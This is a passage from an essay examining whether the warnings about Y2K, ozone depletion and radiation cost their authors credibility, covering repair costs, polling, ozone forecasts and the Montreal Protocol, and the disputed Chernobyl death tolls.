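Late starters could also use what others had already done, and the defenders have better evidence for this. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998 because skilled programmers would be scarce, but automatic tools cut the cost to a few cents. Early starters also published what they had learned about embedded chips, so late starters could check only the few that mattered. Quiggin replies that Australia could therefore have waited and done the same. He may be right, but somebody had to go first,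 and the countries and firms with the most to lose had the best reason to.

According to Umpleby, multinational companies and their Italian suppliers did much of the Y2K work in Italy, apparently without telling the government. When the national coordinator began checking with key utilities, he heard, "It's been fixed." Umpleby's sources had run Y2K programmes and had an interest in believing this, though Quiggin himself writes that Italy limited its repairs to critical systems.

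The last reply is that people under-reported failures. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Deseret News reported that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, told colleagues that some people abroad had later denied faults out of embarrassment. An anonymous reader from the financial industry wrote to Scientific American that his firm and others were having sporadic failures, some of them serious, and would never say so publicly for fear of lawsuits. Secrecy of this kind could hide many billing errors but not a national blackout. And if a firm can fix a fault before its customers notice, it could have waited for the fault to appear, which is Quiggin's point.

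Italy's experience therefore supports Quiggin's policy but not the claim that Y2K was a hoax. Much as he recommends, Italy repaired its critical systems and left most others alone, and it fared well. Hardly any country left its power grid or banks unrepaired, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened to one that did. It is, however, strong evidence against the campaign to check everything.

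Whether a repair was worthwhile depended on its cost as well as the danger. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost an organisation less than 1% of its operating revenue. If a bank spent 0.5% of a year's revenue to prevent a failure that would have cost it 10%, the repair was worthwhile at any chance of failure above 5%. There was almost no reason to check a school's microwave oven, because the possible loss was close to nothing.

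Few managers were free to make this calculation system by system. A manager who chose to fix systems only after they failed would get little credit if this worked and all the blame if it didn't, while one who checked everything was safe either way. American juries had also been hard on companies that knowingly ignored a small risk.

In comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post he wrote for the 25th anniversary, one programmer described finding faults in medical laboratory software that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Another had filled in a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that did not use the date. Quiggin agrees that the repairs were a success for large organisations with critical systems. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had sat on technical committees for Y2K, told Slate in 2009 that 80% to 90% of the money had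 been well spent, but this was a guess, and no government has tried to find out the real figure.

### How relief turned into ridicule

Few Americans expected major problems by the time the date arrived. Gallup (1999) found that the share who did fell from 34% in December 1998 to 7% a year later. On 2 January 2000, most people still credited the repairs for the lack of major problems.

| Date | Pollster | Favourable view of the effort | Unfavourable view |
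|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 1999 | Gallup | 59%: the warnings were a necessary precaution | 38%: they were an unnecessary overreaction |
| 2 January 2000 | CBS News | 63%: time and effort explained the lack of problems | 32%: the problems were never serious |
| January 2024 | YouGov | 14%: a serious problem, effectively managed | 68%: an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources |

The questions differ, and YouGov's was the harshest, because people who thought the problem was both real and exaggerated had to pick one. The youngest people in its sample were about five years old in 1999. Even so, the wording alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 63% to 14%. Much of the fall may have happened quickly. Quiggin's draft cites a survey from 2000 by the publisher CMP Media, in which 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype. He also looked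 at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 treated it as an unfounded scare or referred to the boom and slump in equipment sales.

Loeb blames two misunderstandings. People noticed that the disasters forecast for other countries had not happened, and they believed that nothing had gone wrong at home. In the radio interview he added that the careful warnings were forgotten because programmers checking code at their desks made dull television, while the end of the world made good headlines and sold survival kits. The 1999 Halloween episode of *The Simpsons*, for example, showed planes falling from the sky. People therefore compare the quiet New Year with the wildest forecasts, not with the "bump in the road". In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (2023), Loeb calls this the "condescension of hindsight" and stresses how uncertain the outcome looked at the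 time.

His account fits the preparedness paradox, but the paradox is only part of the explanation, because people who remember the forecasts for Italy as wrong are correct. Loeb also notes in his essay that the Senate committee still had concerns in September 1999, so the calm experts and the alarming public warnings were not as separate as he suggests in the interview.

The people who knew most had little reason to speak up afterwards, since a company that had narrowly avoided a failure gained nothing by announcing it. The Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000 and the Cooperation Center the next day. The press had shown little interest even before the new year, when American officials already had reason to expect few disruptions. Umpleby reports that journalists explained this by saying "Good news is no news."

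### What the ridicule cost

Some people who had warned about Y2K lost credibility. In *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, eWeek's security editor, Larry Seltzer, noted that Yourdon had removed his Y2K material from his website. Seltzer told readers to bear this in mind before consulting Yourdon on anything else. He also suspected consultants of "an awful lot of lying" to earn fees. De Jager was criticized as well, though his warnings had been conditional.

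Governments and companies seem to have escaped most of the blame. In the YouGov poll where 68% called Y2K exaggerated, more people approved than disapproved of how the government, computer companies and banks had handled it. But none of these polls measured whether people would believe the next warning from computer experts, so they don't directly show whether Y2K damaged those experts' credibility.

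A failed prediction in 1999 gives a rough test of whether false alarms made people dismiss warnings about Y2K. Some forecasters had expected computers to fail on 9 September 1999, because 9/9/99 might look like an end-of-file code, but the day passed quietly. Between late August and November, the share of Americans who expected major problems from Y2K went from 11% to 12% in Gallup's polls, and the share planning to stockpile food and water rose from 36% to 40%. The false alarm had no visible effect on expectations or plans, though many people may never have heard of it.

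If Y2K had made executives ignore technical warnings, spending on computer security should also have lagged afterwards. The official bodies closed too early to see whether it did. Later figures are hard to interpret because companies had bought new equipment early, before the deadline, so a slump in 2000 or 2001 could simply mean that their computers were new.

Early signs suggested a gain in credibility rather than a loss. The Senate committee found that executives now gave information security a higher priority, and Bennett urged Clinton to keep the Y2K command centre open to deal with hackers. Slate reported that technical managers had gained standing in their companies, and some experts think that systems built for Y2K helped to keep New York's communications working on 11 September 2001. Most of these judgements come from people who had backed the repairs, but nobody has produced evidence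 that credibility was lost.

Y2K's effect on trust in other warnings is easier to find in people's arguments than in their behaviour. An early example was the Australian columnist who in 2000 went from the quiet New Year to doubts about greenhouse gases. In 2005 Seltzer told his readers not to believe everything experts say, especially their worst cases, and critics of warnings about AI now use Y2K in a similar way. The Conversation's article claims that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite it too, but gives no examples or numbers. These groups had other reasons for their views, and may have found Y2K a convenient example.

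Seltzer also concluded that connected systems are robust because they have so many backups. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. In response, Loeb argued in an essay quoted by Purdue University that this was the kind of failure the Y2K experts had warned about.

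## How did ozone warnings keep their authority while the numbers kept changing?

Ozone warnings kept their authority mainly because the first clear measurements of damage were worse than the forecasts, and because governments then adopted a treaty that required regular revision of the science. Before that, the official American estimate of how much ozone the world would lose had more than doubled and then fallen by at least three-quarters within eight years. Some popular images of ozone loss misled people, and in 1992 NASA scientists warned of a northern ozone hole that did not form.

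### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join up and the chlorine is free to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

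Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked in compounds that don't destroy ozone. In the polar winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine into forms that sunlight can activate in spring. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air over Antarctica while this happens. The forecasts of the 1970s and early 1980s left out these cloud reactions.

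### Four estimates in eight years

The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at roughly the same rate.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

Jacobs reported the first two figures in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), and histories of the treaty usually give the other two. Much of the change came from chemists remeasuring how fast particular reactions run. Each forecast combined dozens of reactions, and a new rate for one of them could double the predicted ozone loss.

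The 1979 American panel expected half of the 16.5% ozone loss it predicted to occur within thirty years. A British government report from about the same time said such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists understood too little about ozone depletion. That caution about precision looks right, since the American estimate had fallen to less than a quarter of its peak by 1984.

The suspected causes also multiplied. A 1985 international assessment co-sponsored by NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, listed the ones scientists had modelled over a dozen years: exhaust from aircraft flying in the stratosphere, then CFCs, then nitrous oxide from fertiliser. Critics could present this as one scare after another. *The Hole Story* (1992), an attack in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that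 by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase. The last point is less damaging than it sounds, because a model could show CFCs destroying a few per cent of the ozone while other gases made up the loss. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone, and methane ties up some of the chlorine.

Manufacturers took advantage of the uncertainty. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health through the ozone layer. It could put off stopping for as long as the estimates kept changing. In 1980 producers and users of CFCs formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued for waiting until the science improved. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes at about the same time.

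The United States had banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, but further regulation stalled until the mid-1980s. The changing numbers probably contributed, though President Reagan's government, in office from 1981, disliked new regulation in general. Scientists can lose influence by revising their estimates honestly, at least while the law requires nobody to act. But any influence the campaign lost this way doesn't fit the definition of a credibility cost, because the Academy was reporting its best estimate each time.

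### The hole that nobody forecast

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published ozone readings from Halley Station in *Nature*. The October values had been falling for years, and in 1983 they dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. (Dobson units measure all the ozone overhead, and the world average is about 300.) NASA's satellite team had seen the same thing. According to RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, the team was confident enough by December 1984 to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman's paper came out first.

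Until then, the argument had been about computer forecasts of a loss of a few per cent, decades away. Now measurements showed that about half the ozone over Antarctica was being lost every spring. Sceptics had suspected the models of exaggerating, but the models had missed the largest effect altogether. The Academy's last estimate before the discovery was the most reassuring of its four.

Farman's team showed that ozone had fallen as CFCs rose, but the readings did not prove that CFCs were the cause. The diplomats negotiating a treaty chose not to use the ozone hole as an argument. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. About two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole reported strong evidence that chlorine had caused the loss.

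In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont had refused earlier that month to honour its 1975 promise, but within two weeks of the panel's report it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Holes, cancers and blind sheep

According to RealClimate, the word "hole" first reached the public in November 1985, when the *New York Times* printed a NASA satellite map. The ozone over Antarctica thins drastically for a couple of months and then recovers, so the word is not literally accurate.

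The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thinks images of this kind did a great deal of good. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, he argues that the ozone hole produced some public understanding and concern, when climate change did not, partly because it came with metaphors people already knew from popular culture, such as a protective shield with something getting through it. It also seemed an immediate danger with a place in everyday life. This is an interpretation of two cases that differ in other ways too, and cheap substitutes for spray cans may have made concern about ozone easier. But the shield image is right on the main point, because less ozone lets more ultraviolet through.

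People also wrongly used the image of the ozone hole to explain climate change. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reported that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change. In the usual version, pollution opens a hole, more sunshine comes in and the planet heats up. Someone who believes this could reasonably conclude that the ban on CFCs has dealt with global warming. The ozone campaign lost no trust through this mistake, and correcting it now falls mostly to people who explain climate change.

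Skin-cancer projections hid more uncertainty than the word "hole" did. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the rule of thumb that each 1% loss of ozone raises ultraviolet at the ground by about 2%. It also quoted the Academy's 1982 estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. The estimate came from the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), a joint report by one committee on chemistry and another on biological effects. Anyone who wanted a total had to multiply the two committees' uncertain results. A 2% loss and the lower cancer figure give 24,000 cases, while the 1979 report's 16.5% loss and the higher figure give 495,000, about twenty times as many.

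Any single number from that range would have been a simplified warning, even if it came from an excellent source. Most skin cancers are also of types that are rarely fatal, and moving from Minnesota to Florida increases a person's ultraviolet exposure far more than a 5% loss of ozone would. The extra cases still matter, but readers need both facts to judge the size of the danger. Nobody can now check the projections, because they assumed emissions that governments then cut.

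The stories of blinded animals had much less evidence behind them. In the early 1990s reporters in southern Chile, which the edge of the Antarctic hole sometimes reaches, wrote about sheep and rabbits that had lost their sight. Al Gore, then a US senator, repeated reports of blind rabbits and blind salmon in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University went to the region and found no rise in eye disease they could attribute to the hole, and the sheep had an infection. The stories came mainly from local people and journalists, so atmospheric chemists had little to retract when the stories were discredited, though critics of the campaign kept citing them for years.

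### The Arctic hole of 1992

NASA's scientists were closely tied to the warning of February 1992, which came out of the second Airborne Arctic Stratospheric Expedition. From October 1991 to March 1992, the expedition's 80 observers flew mostly from Maine and Alaska. They were looking in the north for the chemistry behind the Antarctic ozone hole, because a similar loss would matter more where people live.

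In January the scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound that chlorine forms as it destroys ozone. Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) describes satellite data showing that the compound matched Antarctic winter levels in both amount and extent. Alarmed, the scientists released preliminary results at a press conference on 3 February, before the expedition ended. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, described the press conference as "hastily-called".

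Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* reported that NASA had gone public a month earlier than planned. Ozone over the northernmost United States, Canada, Europe and Russia could fall temporarily by as much as 40% in late winter and early spring. The magazine added that if no huge hole opened in 1992, one could easily open a year or two later. Within five days, the Science News headline *Northern Ozone Hole Deemed Likely* (1992) had turned a possibility into the expected outcome.

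No ozone hole opened over the Arctic, and at the end of April the scientists reported that the region had warmed in time to prevent a possibly significant ozone loss. Kerr (1992) reported the same in *Science*, but the title, *Ozone hole. Not over the Arctic-for now*, kept the warning.

Scientists knew before the press conference that the Arctic might well escape. Physics Today explains that polar clouds are scarcer and shorter-lived in the north than in the south, because the air over the South Pole is colder and more isolated. High chlorine monoxide in January therefore leads to a hole only if the cold lasts until the sunlight returns. *Ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last* (1993), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the satellite instrument, later reported that the stratosphere had warmed in late January 1992 and that chlorine monoxide had then declined. If that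 dating is right, the conditions behind the warning had begun to change days before the press conference, though the scientists may not have had the data yet.

Leaving out a brief comparison with summer sunlight also made the danger seem greater than it was. By the newspaper's rule of thumb, a 40% loss of ozone means about 80% more ultraviolet. In northern Europe, the midday sun in March delivers less than half the ultraviolet of the midday sun in June, so even with the increase, a March day would have stayed below an ordinary summer one. People with pale winter skin, or out on snow, might still have burned unexpectedly.

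The scientists had a case for speaking early. If they had waited for the full analysis, any hole would have come and gone before the public heard of it. The precaution they could offer, covering up on sunny days in March, was easy, so even a modest chance of a hole could justify a warning. But the warning they gave made a hole sound more likely than it was.

Critics attacked the announcement within months, and *Reason* accused NASA of timing it to help its budget request. If that was the aim, it's hard to see what NASA gained. Congress had already made it cut planned spending on the Earth Observing System, a large programme of environmental satellites, from about $17 billion to $11 billion in 1991, and the plan shrank to about $8 billion in 1992. The cuts don't show that the warning hurt NASA's credibility either, since they started before it and came from a general shortage of money.

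The warning quickly affected policy. Within days of the press conference the Senate voted 96 to 0 to phase out CFCs faster, and on 11 February President Bush moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. In November the parties to the Protocol met in Copenhagen and moved the deadline for industrialised countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The parties knew by then that the Arctic hole had not appeared, but they tightened the treaty anyway. They had better reasons than the February warning, chiefly measurements of ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and would probably have acted without the warning.

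The effect on public trust is much less clear, because nobody seems to have polled people about ozone scientists before and after the failed warning. Radio hosts and conservative writers regularly cited the hole that never appeared. In September 1995 a House of Representatives committee heard testimony from sceptics of ozone science, and two Republican congressmen proposed bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out. The bills failed. A few weeks after the hearing, Molina, Rowland and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on ozone. The failed warning may have hurt the scientists' standing with an audience already hostile to regulation, but it did not overturn the phase-out.

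The warning was a false alarm for the spring of 1992. The winter of 1993 stayed cold for longer, and chlorine monoxide remained abundant into early March. Joe Waters, who led the JPL team, this time said, "We do not see an obvious Arctic ozone hole", and asked whether the destruction had been spread thinly over a wide area. Other agencies reported record low ozone readings. A later fact sheet, GDRC's *The MEA Repository*, put the usual Arctic loss at about 15%, in six of the previous nine years. The danger was real, but losses were usually well below the 40% in the headlines. The two worst winters, 2011 and 2020, were exceptionally cold and brought severe losses, but they came 19 and 28 years after the warning. Steinbrecht (2026) also describes significant chemical depletion in early 2025.

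### Revision on a timetable

The February announcement bypassed the procedure ozone scientists normally used to change their claims. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels report before each review. If the evidence justifies faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, the parties can adjust the schedule, by vote if necessary, and the change binds every country without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify.

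The scientific panel's work for 2026 shows how slow and public the process is. On the timetable published by NOAA, authors submitted second drafts by the end of January, outside reviewers read them in late April, and the panel met in Geneva in July to go through the executive summary. Hundreds of scientists contribute or review, so no single person has to admit an error when an estimate changes. Governments have also agreed in advance to expect changes. The 1992 press conference had none of these protections, but a report that takes over a year to prepare could not have warned anyone about the following month.

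The 1989 assessment, which NOAA also co-sponsored, drew on a study of substitutes by more than 50 scientists that fifteen CFC producers had organised and paid for. Industry funding could invite suspicion, but it also made it harder for those companies to dismiss the results. The companies now had substitutes to sell, too, an advantage that supporters of the later Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases lacked with oil and coal companies.

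The National Academy of Sciences had revised its ozone estimates every few years before 1987, and opponents of regulation had used the revisions as a reason to wait. Companies could keep producing CFCs until the science was settled. Under the Montreal Protocol, the cuts stood unless the parties voted to change them, so new evidence altered the speed of an existing policy.

Regular reports also gave the scientists a record that others could check. The 1994 ozone assessment predicted that chlorine and bromine would peak in the lower atmosphere that year and in the stratosphere three to five years later. It expected ozone losses to grow for the rest of the decade, followed by a gradual recovery in the new century. Ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, close to the forecast.

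The reports have also brought unwelcome news. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions of some controlled gases than expected. Countries also report smaller emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than air measurements imply. The parties considered this gap in Kigali in November 2026 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

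### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Few people call the ozone hole a hoax the way they do Y2K, perhaps partly because it still opens every spring. While the Y2K repairs left nothing to see, satellites map the ozone damage each year, and it is shrinking slowly enough for people to watch.

A single year is poor evidence of long-term recovery. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) treated one good season as confirmation in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The next hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at its peak, the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, and the Ozone Secretariat attributed its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex.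 That explanation is sound, since ozone concentrations stayed above those of the worst years. But people who treat a small hole as proof of recovery and a large one as the result of weather invite the criticism that Schneider feared for climate scientists after the hot summer of 1988.

The long-term evidence is much stronger. Ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The 2022 assessment, the most recent to appear in full, expected ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stay in place. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for the end of 2026. The dates may move again. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian environmental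 magazine Down To Earth, describes new research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

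## Did anti-nuclear campaigners pay for overstating the dangers of radiation?

Overstating the dangers of radiation hurt anti-nuclear campaigners mainly by losing them the respect of scientists and a few former allies. Nobody has shown that it also lost them public support or policy influence. Governments turned away from nuclear power after accidents and steep rises in building costs, and many have returned to it since 2022 because they need electricity. Scientists who warned of nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, made a more visible mistake in 1991, but other researchers still take the danger seriously.

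### Sternglass and the infant deaths

Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, made some of the most alarming early claims. In 1969 he argued that fallout from weapons tests had killed hundreds of thousands of infants, and that fallout from a nuclear war could wipe out the next generation. He reported that infant mortality in a band of states from Texas to the Carolinas had risen by 40% to 50% five years after the first test, which took place in New Mexico in 1945. Critics replied that the wind that day had blown the local fallout north-east, so hardly any could have reached those states.

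Sternglass (1970), in *Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation*, made a similar claim about the small releases from working reactors. Staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission replied in *Critique of "Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation"* that he had drawn invalid conclusions about both doses and deaths from selected counties in Illinois. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, so it was not a neutral judge. But the US Public Health Service also found that he had "grossly overestimated" people's exposure and that infant deaths did not follow the reactor's emissions. Alice Stewart, the British epidemiologist who had linked X-rays in pregnancy to childhood cancer, rejected his figures too.

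Fallout may still have killed infants close to the test. Tucker and Alvarez (2019), in *Trinity*, drew attention to state health records that officials had ignored for some seventy years. They show unusually high infant mortality in the New Mexico counties downwind. Families there would have received far larger doses than anyone in the Carolinas, so the records do not support Sternglass's figures, but they do give people near test sites a reason to distrust official reassurance. Sternglass lost most of his scientific audience and went on writing for campaigners for decades.

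### One accident, many death tolls

Estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl run from 4,000 to nearly a million. Doctors can tell that radiation caused most of the thyroid cancers in children who lived nearby, because the disease is normally very rare at that age. Other cancers from the accident look like any others, so researchers have to calculate how many there will be. They multiply the average dose by the number of people exposed and by a risk per unit of dose, which comes largely from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Most official bodies assume the risk rises in a straight line from zero, so even the smallest dose adds a little risk.

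In *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2006) estimated that 570 million Europeans had received an average of 0.5 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert, the unit of dose) from the accident in the following twenty years. Natural sources gave them about 20 mSv over the same period. The total dose from the accident was 570 million × 0.0005 = 285,000 person-sieverts. In *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, Gronlund (2011) derived a risk of 0.057 fatal cancers per sievert from a US National Academy of Sciences report. Multiplying the total dose by this risk gives about 16,000 deaths, which is also the central estimate from Cardis and colleagues' more detailed models.

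For the average European, this is an added risk of about 1 in 35,000. Cardis and colleagues gave a range of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths and doubted that anyone could ever detect them in national statistics, because Europe can expect several hundred million cancers from other causes by 2065.

The figure of 4,000 comes from a similar calculation for the 600,000 people with the largest doses. Including people in the less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine brings the total to 9,000. The last column of the table shows the deaths divided by the total dose.

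| Population | Number of people | Average dose | Total dose (person-sieverts) | Predicted deaths | Deaths per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 39,600 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus residents of other contaminated areas | 6 million | 14 mSv | 84,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| Europe | 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 285,000 | 16,000 | 0.056 |

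The calculations for the two smaller groups date from 1996 and imply nearly twice as many deaths per sievert as the later one for Europe. Using the older rate throughout would raise the European total to roughly 30,000, while using the newer one would reduce the 4,000 to little more than 2,000.

Counting the whole world raises the total again. Gronlund, a physicist who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated about 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000, from a dose of 465,000 person-sieverts. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) mentions a figure of about 60,000, based on an older dose estimate more than twice as large as the one behind the 16,000 figure.

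Careful researchers could defend estimates of the Chernobyl death toll from 4,000 to 60,000, depending on whom they counted and which doses and risks they used. If very small doses do no harm, most of the estimated deaths outside the contaminated areas would not have occurred. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, accepted in *The Chernobyl death toll* that the real number could be lower or higher than the standard method gives.

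Greenpeace (2006) went beyond this range, using national cancer statistics from Belarus to predict about 270,000 cancers, 93,000 of them fatal. Cardis and colleagues had found that cancer rates were rising across Europe before the accident, and that the steeper rise in the most contaminated regions came mainly from better diagnosis and record-keeping. A forecast based on such statistics can easily include cancers that radiation did not cause. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes peaceful nuclear power, accused Greenpeace of unsound science. The figure was an overstatement, though less than twice the highest standard estimate.

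The largest total had much weaker support. In a 2009 book, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claimed that Chernobyl had killed 985,000 people by 2004. They reached this number by blaming the accident for increased deaths from many diseases, some with no known link to radiation. The New York Academy of Sciences published the book, which made it look respectable, but later stated that nobody had peer-reviewed the translation. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?* called the estimate "very hard to credit". A 2011 column on Common Dreams nevertheless listed it at the upper end of a rising scale of estimates, which might lead a reader to take the middle as a fair compromise.

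### Officials simplified too

In September 2005 the IAEA, the World Health Organization and other UN bodies issued a press release, which Scoop reprinted as *Chernobyl*, promising "definitive answers". Its opening sentence gave an eventual death toll of up to 4,000 without mentioning that this covered only the most exposed people. Scientific American noticed that the supposedly new number came from work done in 1996. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise* (2006), called the report deceptive.

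*Chernobyl's death toll*, by the journalist Rob Edwards, reports that Zhanat Carr, a WHO radiation scientist, later admitted that the press release and the report behind it had been a "political communication tool". It also gives the IAEA's explanation that the agency had highlighted the figure of 4,000 deaths to counter much higher figures. Campaigners' overstatements thus helped provoke an official understatement, which campaigners could then fairly criticise. Greenpeace called the 4,000 figure a "gross simplification", and by April 2006 the WHO was giving a figure of up to 9,000, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*.

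Baverstock and Williams thought the international response "unjustifiably reassuring" for another reason. In 1992, when doctors first reported a rise in thyroid cancer among children in Belarus, many scientists abroad were sceptical because they thought radioactive iodine carried little risk. The doctors were right, and Gronlund counts some 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005, 15 of them fatal. Baverstock and Williams also point out that researchers did not detect the increase in solid cancers among Japanese bomb survivors until 1974, so the lack of a detected increase in the twenty years after Chernobyl does little to rule one out.

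### The deaths left out of the comparison

The campaign's largest omission was the harm from the fuels that replace nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut almost half its reactors at once and planned to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts additional deaths at 1,100 a year.

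At 1,100 deaths a year, the extra air pollution would take less than fifteen years to kill 16,000 people, the number that Cardis and colleagues expect Chernobyl to kill in Europe over eighty years. Researchers reach both figures by multiplying a small risk per unit of pollution by millions of people, and nobody can identify the victims. A campaigner who accepts an estimate of tens of thousands of Chernobyl deaths on this basis has no obvious reason to ignore the 1,100 a year. Supporters of nuclear power can't fairly cite the 1,100 while claiming that Chernobyl killed fewer than fifty people.

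The monetary cost is less certain than the direction of the effect. Deaths account for 70 per cent of the $12 billion estimate, or about $7.6 million for each of the 1,100 deaths, so the total depends heavily on the value economists put on a life. In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the phase-out would look worthwhile only if policymakers significantly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

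Campaigners can reply that they wanted wind and solar power, not coal, to replace the reactors. Germany has since built a great deal of both, and its use of coal has fallen steeply. But while coal plants were still running, keeping the reactors open would have displaced more of their output. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, which analysed hourly electricity data, also found that the closures had raised carbon emissions.

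Campaigners seem to have lost little by leaving out the comparison with air pollution, perhaps because few voters noticed. Jarvis and colleagues, quoted in World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, thought the public had a limited understanding of how harmful air pollution is.

### Monbiot against Caldicott

George Monbiot, an environmental columnist for the *Guardian* who declared his support for nuclear power days after Fukushima, did make the comparison with coal. At the end of March 2011 he debated Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor and the best-known anti-nuclear campaigner, and then asked for her sources. In *Evidence Meltdown*, Monbiot (2011) reported that she had sent nine documents, made up of newspaper articles, press releases and an advertisement. One press release led him to the National Academy of Sciences report, whose findings on inherited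 damage contradicted her claims. He concluded that the anti-nuclear movement had misled the world about radiation.

Caldicott (2011), in *How Nuclear Apologists Mislead World over Radiation*, accused Monbiot of overlooking the radioactive material that people breathe in or swallow. She also argued that the WHO had made no statements on radiation and health since a 1959 agreement with the IAEA. Monbiot replied that the WHO had published a 167-page report on Chernobyl in 2006. Caldicott was right that the Academy considered no dose entirely safe, but its risk estimate gives about 27,000 deaths worldwide, which undermines the figure of 980,000 that she was defending.

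Monbiot's account was also incomplete. He quoted UN scientists who had seen no persuasive evidence of health effects in the general population other than thyroid cancer, but did not mention the thousands of deaths that the standard calculations predict and that could not be detected statistically.

This is the clearest loss of credibility in the nuclear case, because Monbiot named the overstatements as his reason for turning on the movement. He had already announced his support for nuclear power, for other reasons. Opponents of the movement quickly used the quarrel. The headline of Reason's *Environmentalist George Monbiot Says Greens Have Been Lying About Nuclear Power* changed "misled" to "lying", and advocates of nuclear power later put his sentence on their slides. Other campaigners did not change their position. In New Left Review's *How the Greens Learned to Love Nuclear Power*, Alexander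 Cockburn maintained that Chernobyl had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

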